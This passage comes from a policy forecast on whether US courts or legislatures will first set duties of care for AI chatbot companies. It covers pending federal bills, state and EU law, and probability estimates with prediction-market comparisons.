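These laws may matter more as evidence in negligence suits. Under California law, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety statute, the breach caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. A family whose child died after January 1, 2026 could therefore use a missing protocol to prove negligence, instead of asking jurors to decide for themselves what a careful chatbot company does. The Raines can't, because their son died in 2025. OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a companion, though ChatGPT's memory and conversational style weaken that argument.

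A judgment won this way would count for the courts under the forecast's rules, because the claim would still be negligence. A judgment based on SB 243 alone would count for neither side, because the law only lists particular steps. So a legislature that passes a narrow law can make courts more likely to impose the broad duty first.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal started as a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to Roll Call, it would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use one. Trahan's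 office wrote that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft a compromise "which means that everyone hates it" and advised Congress not to pass it, though it thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum.

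Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft over seven weeks and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to a congressional press release on the site Capitol Releases, Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft but endorsed the bill because its preemption covers only catastrophic risk. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, quotes a co-sponsor who presents the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork".

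The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the FRONTIER Act sets a safety standard

The bill's requirements depend on a company's size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would almost certainly count as "very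 large".

For this last judgment, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does supply a standard, defining acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. This test could be lenient. Suppose a model had a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that killed a million people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths, and a developer could argue that the model's medical uses would save more lives. Most people would probably still want to know why the company was taking that risk.

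It is also unclear whether a developer would have to meet the standard. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the standard as the benchmark for the outside assessment and lists no separate duty to meet it. The developer would have to respond to the assessor's recommendations and publish a redacted report. But the bill also tells the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could require developers to meet the standard.

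The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a second could last 90 days and be renewed if the secretary made a new finding. A company that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully ignored one could go to prison. Courts could set aside the 90-day order, but until it was issued they could review the first order only on constitutional grounds.

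The FRONTIER Act would begin as a disclosure law, so the forecast's catastrophic-risk question would resolve in favor of the legislature only if the department made the benchmark compulsory or issued its first emergency order. This could take a while, since the department would have 180 days to write the main rules and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to states and courts

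The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that places new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but the bill's text doesn't name them. A state could argue from the word "new" that laws already in force would survive, though the word "enforce" suggests they would not.

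The preemption section has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Because developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks, there could be months when neither California nor the federal government could punish a company for breaking its own safety plan. This wouldn't affect the disclosure question, which SB 53 has already resolved.

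Injury suits look fairly safe from preemption. The bill protects generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence and product liability law qualify. A claim that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide is also outside the three areas. But the preemption section has no sentence like the one that helped Larsen against General Motors in 1968, which preserved common-law claims. It also uses the word "requirement", which the Supreme Court interpreted in the cigarette and Roundup cases to include jury verdicts.

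The claim most vulnerable to the bill would be that a developer should have warned the public about dangerous test results, because the bill covers disclosure of such results to anyone. The state attorneys general who want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models might also have trouble. They rely on general consumer law, which one clause of the bill protects. But another clause protects consumer-protection rules on the use of AI only if they place no substantive obligations on developers over training or release, and OpenAI would certainly cite that clause.

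The bill would make the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers immune from nearly all suits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue an assessor only in federal court, for death or serious physical injury, and with clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct. The developer would have no such immunity, but if a disaster bankrupted it, victims could rarely turn to the assessor for compensation.

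### Rival proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Duty it would create | Effect on state AI laws | Effect on injury suits in state court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Disclosure, with emergency orders | Displaces those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Small, apart from the assessors' immunity |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Disclosure and federal safety requirements | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Probably small |
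| Senate negotiations | No text published by mid-September | Catastrophic risk | Overrides them | Depends on the wording |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | User protection | Displaces only conflicting laws | Adds a federal claim alongside them |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer take the opposite approach to preemption. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes their SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Utah Republican, stressed that it leaves room for states to set their own safeguards. The three published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, draft text on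 December 2.

A federal minimum standard is better for state-court plaintiffs than a federal maximum, but it doesn't guarantee that courts will allow their claims, since companies could still cite *Geier*, the airbag ruling.

Stan reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care requiring AI companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps.

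The federal proposal would set a standard by law, like the one in SB 1047. It would also override state AI laws, but it has no text yet, so nobody can say whether it would block injury suits. It poses a greater risk to plaintiffs than the FRONTIER Act does. If federal law sets the level of care for catastrophic risk and officials have approved a model, a company can argue that a jury should not second-guess them, much as Monsanto argued about its label.

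The AI LEAD Act would settle the user-protection question, which the FRONTIER Act and the Senate's plan would leave open. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill. It would let injured people and attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court over unreasonable design and missing warnings, and it would leave states free to pass stronger laws. Durbin is retiring in January, so the bill needs a new Democratic sponsor.

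Other senators have proposed a less ambitious disclosure measure that the FTC would enforce, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

Outside groups disagree mainly about preemption. In a September letter, ARI (2026), the group Carson leads, joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in asking Senate leaders for mandatory standards written by the government instead of the companies, with independent audits and room for stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) presents the industry's side through Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The three state frontier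 laws are so similar that they are weak evidence of a patchwork, though the companies' point that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow is reasonable.

### The White House and the Colorado suit

President Trump's main request of Congress on AI has been to preempt state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws. On December 11 that year, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing officials to draft a bill that would displace many of those laws but not the ones on child safety. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, so its effect depends on judges and Congress.

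Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closer than any other American AI statute to a general duty of care. It required developers and users of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. In May, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that dropped the duty of reasonable care.

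The duty in Colorado's Act concerned discrimination, not injury, so it would not have settled the user-protection question. Still, the Act shows that a signed law may never take effect, since Colorado had already postponed it once and it never bound anyone. It is hard to tell how much the federal suit contributed, since businesses and the governor had wanted changes for two years.

Trump's position has shifted. In September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, but later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He has accepted voluntary measures, including a June order that set up optional federal reviews of new frontier models.

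Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will decide which bills get hearings and votes, which should help bills built like the SAFE AI Act. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports on their plans for AI. Safety guardrails also have public support, with 91% of Americans wanting them in a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

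A bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants to displace state laws, while many Democrats want to keep them. The most likely bargain is therefore a federal standard in exchange for some preemption of state laws. Obernolte and Trahan wrote a proposal of this kind, and Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing one.

### The European Union

European legislators have already imposed all three kinds of duty. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before that date. Every provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model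 is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The duty to mitigate goes further than SB 53, because a regulator can decide that a company has not done enough. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 lets each company set its own limit and commits it not to release a model that exceeds that limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the forecast's American criteria, the mitigation duty would probably count as a catastrophic-risk duty, though a company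 could argue that it still sets its own standard.

In May, negotiators for the Parliament and member governments agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, the new date would be August 2028. The negotiators did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

For injured users, the more important law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026. It classifies software, including AI, as a product, whereas Judge Schulman still has to decide whether ChatGPT is one. A person who suffers physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can order a company to hand over evidence and presume that the product was defective if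 the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

The directive covers only products that reach the market after December 9, so a death in 2025 falls under the old rules, which did not clearly apply to software. National parliaments must also write the directive into their own law. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot sue a private company under the directive itself and must wait for the national law.

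## Calculating which comes first, and by when

Courts have about a 33% chance of being the first to set a general duty to protect chatbot users, with a deadline of the end of 2030, and legislatures have about a 20% chance. For a duty covering catastrophic risk, legislatures have about a 23% chance of being first by then and courts have 9%. In both cases, the most likely outcome is that nobody will have set the duty by the deadline. These are the forecast's own estimates, and many of the inputs are judgment calls, so each input appears below with a reason and readers can substitute their own.

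### What history alone suggests

The lawsuit clock gave yearly rates of 4.8% for courts and 2.4% for legislatures. If only one route existed, its chance of acting within T years would be 1 − exp(−rate × T). The ends of 2027, 2028 and 2030 are roughly one, two and four years away, so the chances would be 5%, 9% and 18% for courts, and 2%, 5% and 9% for legislatures.

These figures don't reflect anything specific to AI, such as the ten states already suing OpenAI. The forecast therefore also estimates each route from the stages a suit or bill must pass, then averages the two results. Equal weights are hard to defend in detail. The historical record has few events and involves products unlike chatbots, while the stage estimates use current facts but depend on more guesswork.

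### From complaint to judgment

A private injury suit resolves the user-protection question only if it gets through four stages.

| Stage | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judges leave some injury claim for a jury | 85% | Claims survived in Garcia's case and in the Los Angeles social media cases |
| A trial that is due to start ends in a verdict, not a settlement | 35% | One of the first three Los Angeles social media trials did |
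| The jury finds against the company, at least in part | 55% | See below |
| The judge enters judgment on the verdict | 90% | The trial judges in the K.G.M. and Tesla cases both upheld the verdicts |

The third estimate is the least certain. Plaintiffs generally lose more product-liability trials than they win, and smokers lost their suits against tobacco companies for decades. But juries in Miami, Santa Fe and Los Angeles found against Tesla, Meta and YouTube within eight months, and the first chatbot trials will probably feature strong cases. The last stage covers only the trial judge's decision, since a later reversal on appeal does not change how the question resolves.

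Multiplying the last three stages gives 17.3% for each trial that is due to start. Including the first stage lowers it to 14.7%.

The social media suits give a rough timetable. Families began filing in 2022, the first verdict came about four years later, and three trials had been due to start by November 2026. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, so at the same pace, the first chatbot trial would start in the second half of 2029 and the third around the middle of 2030. Chatbot cases could move faster because the main evidence is a transcript and most have one main defendant. The forecast gives a 10% chance that a trial is due to start by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and it assumes three trials by the end of 2030.

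### Why 33 suits are not 33 chances

The 33 coordinated suits share their biggest legal risks, so the 85% applies once, to the whole group. Judge Schulman will decide for all of them whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its answers are protected speech and whether Section 230 applies. If he or the appeals court accepts a speech defence that covers negligence as well as strict liability, nearly all 33 will fail. Treating the suits as separate 14.7% chances would put the probability of at least one judgment above 99%, which is far too high.

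The number of trials matters more than the number of suits, and courts hold few trials. They sometimes merge those as well. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* covers a plaintiffs' lawyer who asked for one trial instead of two, over the objection of a Meta lawyer who called them "fundamentally different cases". With three trials, the chance of at least one judgment by the end of 2030 is

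0.85 × (1 − 0.827³) = 37%

where 0.827 is the chance that a single trial produces no judgment. For the ends of 2027 and 2028 the figures are 1.5% and 7%.

Some cases elsewhere are partly independent of the San Francisco rulings. The Tumbler Ridge suits concern what OpenAI knew about the shooter, and federal judges will hear them. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* covers a proposed class action by women over sexual images of them that Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated. An argument that defeats a suicide case may not defeat theirs. The judge only refused to pause or move that suit, so the ruling isn't evidence about whether the claims are sound.

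### What the states' suits add

State suits can resolve the user-protection question through a consent judgment, without a trial. The forecast gives a 65% chance that OpenAI settles with at least one state by the end of 2030, a 75% chance that the terms require safer design or warnings, and an 85% chance that a judge enters them as an order. Multiplied together, these give 41%. If OpenAI doesn't settle, a contested judgment could still resolve the question. The forecast gives a 50% chance each that a case reaches judgment in time, that the state wins, and that it wins on harm claims instead of advertising claims. This adds 4 points, for a total of 46% after rounding.

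Meta settled less than three years after the states' joint complaint, and TikTok settled with Alabama sooner than that. Based on these settlements, the forecast puts 15% of the 46% before the end of 2027 and 45% of it before the end of 2028, which gives probabilities of 7% and 21%.

The eight suits from October are closer to one chance of a binding duty than to eight, because the settlement talks will probably be a single negotiation, with Meta's terms as the obvious model. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states filed the suits separately but that many of the claims resemble those Meta had just settled. Eight judges will rule separately, so OpenAI could still win in Kansas and lose in Iowa.

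The outcomes of private and state suits are also linked. A ruling that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech would weaken both, and a company that has settled with the states has more reason to settle with families. The forecast therefore halves the private suits' chance before combining it with the states' chance. By the end of 2030, the states' chance is 46% and the private suits' is 37%, so the combined chance is 46% plus half of 37% of the remaining 54%, or 56%. The same calculation gives 8% for 2027 and 24% for 2028.

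Courts would find it much harder to set a catastrophic-risk duty. The same settlement and court-order estimates apply, but there is only an estimated 12% chance that the terms include an enforceable limit on mass harm, so this route contributes 7 percentage points. A contested injunction adds perhaps 2 points, and a judgment after a disaster adds 1. The total is 10% by the end of 2030, or 1.5% and 4.5% at the two earlier dates. This estimate gives no weight to history because the court duties on the lawsuit clock all protected individuals from injury or loss, and none set a standard for mass harm.

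### How often Congress passes AI bills

In *From Proposals to Enactment*, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin followed 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and 89 stalled in committee. The study reports that 4.23% reached a final outcome, but its counts of three passed and one declined give 2.7%.

The researchers also found that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. The forecast does not use this finding because the evidence is weak. The researchers tested twelve features of the bills, and three successes are too few for a model to learn much about which features predict success.

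The chance that Congress passes an AI safety statute is better estimated by counting years than from the 2% passage rate for individual bills, since dozens of bills compete and only one has to pass. Congress went about eight and two-thirds years in that record without such a statute. Adding half an event, as before, gives a rate of 0.5 / 8.67, or 5.8% a year, and a 21% chance of a statute within four years.

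The midterm elections justify a higher figure. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, report that more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asks both candidates to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority for a "day-one plan" and suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Such a ban would count as a catastrophic-risk duty.

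But the same letter gives the Democrats at most 56 seats, four short of the 60 they need to end debate. They also need President Trump's signature on any bill until January 2029. A leader's strong interest has not been enough before. Chuck Schumer made AI policy a priority as majority leader in 2023, but no safety statute followed. Hickok and Rotenberg fault him for doing much of the work behind closed doors. The most recent bipartisan attempt, by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

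The forecast gives a 2% chance that a federal AI safety statute will be in force by the end of 2027, 12% by the end of 2028 and 40% by the end of 2030. Most of the increase comes after the next president takes office.

Such a statute might contain neither duty. The forecast gives a 45% chance that it sets a catastrophic-risk standard, because the Senate negotiators wanted one but the FRONTIER Act may not contain one. The chance that it creates a general duty to users is 25%. That duty has fewer sponsors, although *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, wants to hold developers liable for their products. The chance of a user-protection duty through the federal route is therefore 0.5%, 3% and 10% by the three dates, and the chance of a catastrophic-risk duty is 1%,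 5% and 18%.

### State bills and the 2027 calendar

Bills that set a broad standard and passed a state legislature are a better sample than all state bills, because legislatures pass many narrow AI laws. At least four have passed since 2024: California's SB 1047 and AB 1064, New York's original RAISE Act, and Colorado's law on discrimination by AI. None led to a binding standard. Adding half a success and half a failure to that record gives the next such bill a 0.5 / 5, or 10%, chance of leading to one.

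The calendar limits how soon a new state law can count. Most legislatures convene in January 2027, but a California bill signed that autumn would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, one day too late for the first date. Texas laws often start on September 1, so a Texas bill could take effect in time. California will also have a new governor, because Newsom, who vetoed both California bills, could not run again. Laws from the 2030 sessions will mostly take effect in 2031, so the sessions that matter are those of 2027, 2028 and 2029.

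The forecast is that three broad bills on duties to users will pass a legislature in those sessions, one of them in time to take effect by the end of 2028. There is a one-in-four chance that one will pass in time to take effect by the end of 2027. If each bill has a 10% chance of success, the chance of a duty through the state route is 2.5% by the end of 2027, 10% by the end of 2028 and 27% once all three bills are counted. A duty that protects only minors counts, because a consent judgment modelled on Meta's would also protect only minors and would count for the courts.

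The forecast is for two bills on catastrophic risk, with an even chance of one in time for 2028 and a one-in-ten chance of one in time for 2027. California, New York and Illinois have already settled on similar disclosure laws, and their legislators may wait for Congress. The resulting probabilities are 1%, 5% and 19%.

### Combining the estimates

The table gives each route's chance of acting by each date if the other route did not exist. The stage figures for legislatures combine Congress and the states.

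| Question and route | Method | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User protection, courts | History | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| | Stages | 8% | 24% | 56% |
| | Average | 6.5% | 16.5% | 37% |
| User protection, legislatures | History | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| | Stages | 3% | 13% | 34% |
| | Average | 2.5% | 9% | 21.5% |
| Catastrophic risk, courts | Stages only | 1.5% | 4.5% | 10% |
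| Catastrophic risk, legislatures | History | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| | Stages | 2% | 10% | 34% |
| | Average | 2% | 7.5% | 21.5% |

The competing-risks formula then gives the probability that courts act first and the probability that legislatures do. Because their rates change over time, this forecast applies the formula separately to 2027, to 2028, and to 2029 and 2030 together. A probability P converts to an accumulated rate of −ln(1 − P), where ln is the natural logarithm.

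For user protection in 2027, the courts' 6.5% converts to a rate of 0.067 and the legislatures' 2.5% to 0.025. These add up to 0.092, so the chance that either acts is 1 − exp(−0.092), or about 9%. The courts' share is 0.067 / 0.092, or 73%, so the chance of acting first that year is about 6% for courts and 2% for legislatures. The 2028 calculation applies the increase in each rate to the 91% chance that neither has acted, and the last period works the same way. By the end of 2030, there is a 33% chance that courts have acted first, a 17% chance that legislatures have, and a 49% chance that neither has acted.

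### Accidents, preemption and copying

So far the arithmetic treats the routes as independent. Three links between them could change the result.

The largest is a serious accident, which would speed up both routes, and probably legislatures more, as Nader's book and the traffic deaths did in 1966. Even an event that hurts nobody can move a bill. LawAI reports that Representative Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to back the June draft. Professional forecasters at a Metaculus workshop thought meaningful American AI policy was unlikely before 2027, but likelier if an AI incident came first. The forecast gives a 20% chance that an AI system plays a large part in a deadly or very costly accident during 2027. If one happens, the forecast raises the courts' rate by a quarter and the legislatures' rate to two and a half times its level from 2028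 onward.

Federal preemption would slow both courts and legislatures. The forecast gives a 15% chance that federal law blocks broad state AI duties and some injury suits during 2027 without creating a general duty of its own. In that case, the legislatures' rate would halve from 2028, and the courts' rate would fall by 30%, since suits under general consumer law would probably survive. Some forecasters have thought preemption more likely. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* stood at 38% in November 2025, but only a handful of people had traded, and a law that merely penalises states for regulating AI would count. The White House has since pressed for preemption, including in legislative recommendations that CSIS dates to March 2026. A Democratic Congress is less likely to agree without a federal standard in return.

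The third link is that verdicts prompt statutes, as the tobacco settlement did. The forecast makes no adjustment for this, because a judgment against a chatbot company, if it counts, settles the user-protection question before any statute it prompts.

Weighting the three situations (an accident at 20%, preemption at 15%, neither at 65%) raises the legislatures' chance on user protection by the end of 2030 from 17% to 20% and barely changes the courts' chance. On catastrophic risk, it raises the legislatures' chance from 20% to 23%.

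### The estimates

The table below gives this forecast's estimates as percentages, in the order low / central / high. The low case halves every yearly rate and the high case doubles it, which roughly matches the uncertainty in the historical court record. The chance that neither courts nor legislatures act is therefore highest in the low case. Some sets add up to 99 or 101 because of rounding.

| Question | By the end of | Courts first | Legislatures first | Neither yet |
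|---|---|---|---|---|
| User protection | 2027 | 3 / 6 / 12 | 1 / 2 / 5 | 95 / 91 / 83 |
| | 2028 | 8 / 16 / 28 | 5 / 9 / 16 | 87 / 75 / 56 |
| | 2030 | 19 / 33 / 48 | 12 / 20 / 28 | 69 / 48 / 24 |
| Catastrophic risk | 2027 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 4 | 98 / 97 / 93 |
| | 2028 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 4 / 8 / 16 | 93 / 87 / 76 |
| | 2030 | 5 / 9 / 15 | 13 / 23 / 38 | 82 / 68 / 47 |

In the central case, the chance that someone sets a user-protection duty by the end of 2030 is slightly more than even. That is about the rough upper limit drawn earlier from ChatGPT's record, but that limit leaves out the ten states suing OpenAI. The low case is a better fit for readers who doubt that those suits will end like Meta's.

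The forecast is most sensitive to how much weight history gets. Based on history alone, courts have a 17% chance of acting first on user protection by the end of 2030. Using only the stage estimates raises that chance to 47%, before any adjustment for accidents and preemption.

The most important input about AI itself is the chance of a consent judgment that changes ChatGPT. Cutting it from 41% to 15% lowers the courts' probability to 23% and leaves the legislatures' at 21%, so the two become about equally likely to come first. The private trials get most of the press coverage but matter much less. Halving each trial's chance of producing a judgment lowers the courts' probability by only about two percentage points.

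The forecast for catastrophic risk depends most on Congress. If a federal statute had a 60% chance of being in force by the end of 2030, instead of 40%, and a 70% chance of setting a standard, instead of 45%, the legislatures' chance of coming first would rise from 23% to about 33%.

### Prediction markets and other forecasts

Most public forecasts on AI safety law concern Congress, and several cover 2026. In June, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027* showed a price of 9% on Polymarket, where people bet real money. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026* showed 17% on Kalshi, a rival exchange. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* gave the Kalshi price in March as 32%. About a month after June, 820 forecasters put the chance at 21% in Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*.

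Much of the gap between 9% and 21% probably comes from the wording. Polymarket's question requires a signed bill that bans certain AI systems, limits training or restricts uses. Metaculus's question also accepts an executive order, and a duty to report incidents is enough. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which quotes the Metaculus definition and resolves the same way, stood at 26% in May. Kalshi's rules include limits on selling American language models abroad, which have little to do with safety duties. If Congress had passed SB 53, it would have satisfied Metaculus's wording but probably not Polymarket's or Kalshi's.

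Thin trading is the other problem. The Kalshi market had attracted about $7,100 in total, and $31 in the day before the price was recorded. The Polymarket market was more active, with 597 traders according to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*, but only about $13,000 was available to trade against, so one determined bettor could have moved the price.

In December 2025, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 69% chance that a law requiring safety evaluations or licensing would be in force before 2029, and a 66% chance before 2030. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because any law in force before 2029 also meets the later deadline. The market covers an event close to the forecast's catastrophic-risk duty, but too few people had traded to correct the error.

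Longer-range forecasts are more useful. In June 2026 a Metaculus question gave a 35% chance of mandatory federal safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029. Another Metaculus question, with 34 forecasters, gave a 45% chance that before 2035 developers will have to let accredited outside bodies evaluate some AI systems for catastrophic risks. The 35% is not directly comparable with the 8% that this forecast gives legislatures on catastrophic risk by the end of 2028, because the Metaculus question is broader. Its full wording, given in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), accepts regulations and executive orders as well as laws, and counts a measure once it is adopted. It would also count a test that developers must run but need not pass, which this forecast would not.

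An older, narrower Metaculus question, *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), had a forecast of 10% for a veto over frontier models before 2028. That forecast dates from the summer of 2025, before the FRONTIER Act proposed emergency orders. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and experienced forecasters when a major government will restrict a model's release. A Chinese or European order could resolve that question, and a government could issue a single order without creating any lasting duty.

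The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* has stricter criteria for which laws count. Its background note distinguishes broad regulation from narrow laws such as the Take It Down Act, much as this forecast separates a general duty of care from a list of steps.

### Updating after a ruling or a vote

The probabilities should change as judges rule and committees vote. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of an event are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if the event is going to happen divided by the probability of the news if it is not.

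Suppose that on March 1, 2027, Judge Schulman lets the negligence claims in the coordinated cases go ahead. Before the ruling, the chance that courts come first on user protection by the end of 2030 is 33%, or odds of 0.33 / 0.67 = 0.49. Suppose also that such a ruling is 91% likely if courts are going to come first and 82% likely if they are not. Weighted by the 33% and 67% chances of those outcomes, these figures average to the 85% used in the first stage.

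The likelihood ratio is 0.91 / 0.82, or 1.11. The new odds are 0.49 × 1.11 = 0.55, which is a probability of 35%. If he dismisses every claim instead, the ratio is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The odds fall to 0.25 and the probability to 20%.

A first ruling in the families' favor would add 2 points and a dismissal would take away 13, because most people expected the families to win that ruling. Newspapers would probably report a win as a breakthrough, but a forecaster who had already assumed it should barely change the estimate. A dismissal would still leave some chance, because the state suits would continue and the families could appeal.

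A committee vote on a federal bill would move the forecast much more, because votes are rarer. Stan reports that Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026, cancelled one session for voting on AI legislation before the August recess. If a bill with a catastrophic-risk standard gets a favourable committee vote in 2027, the chance of a federal law by the end of 2030 rises from 18% to about 40%, on the earlier assumption that such votes are three times as common for bills that become law as for bills that don't. The vote should count for less if the bill's sponsors control the committee but lack 60 votes on the Senate floor.

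### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probability forecasts was. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% for everything scores 0.25.

With only weeks left in 2025, the Manifold market on a national law gave a 34% chance that one would be in force before January 1, 2026. None was, so the market scored 0.34², or 0.116. A forecaster who had answered 2% would have scored 0.0004. The 2025 version of the Polymarket question on an AI safety bill also resolved no, so a forecaster who had relied on the base rate would have done well on both.

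The table of estimates contains twelve statements to score, one for each route, question and date. For example, the forecast gives a 6% chance that courts will have come first on user protection by the end of 2027. That statement scores 0.0036 if they have not and 0.88 if they have. The twelve statements are not independent. One early consent judgment would settle the user-protection statements for all three dates, so a good or bad average might reflect a single event. It helps to score the historical rates alongside the full forecast, because if the historical 5%, 9% and 18% for courts score better in 2030, the stage estimates added more noise than information.

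## What each outcome would change at AI companies

According to the forecast, courts are more likely to be first to protect chatbot users, and legislatures are more likely to be first to limit catastrophic risk. These two outcomes would change a company's work in different ways.

### Under a judgment, a statute, or both

If courts set binding user-protection duties first, they will most likely do so through a consent judgment like Meta's, with default settings for minors and an outside auditor. After the LabMD ruling, the terms would have to be specific. OpenAI might have to estimate every user's age, interrupt certain conversations, employ trained staff to review signs of crisis, and keep records for the auditor. Its competitors would not be bound by the judgment but would probably copy the cheaper parts.

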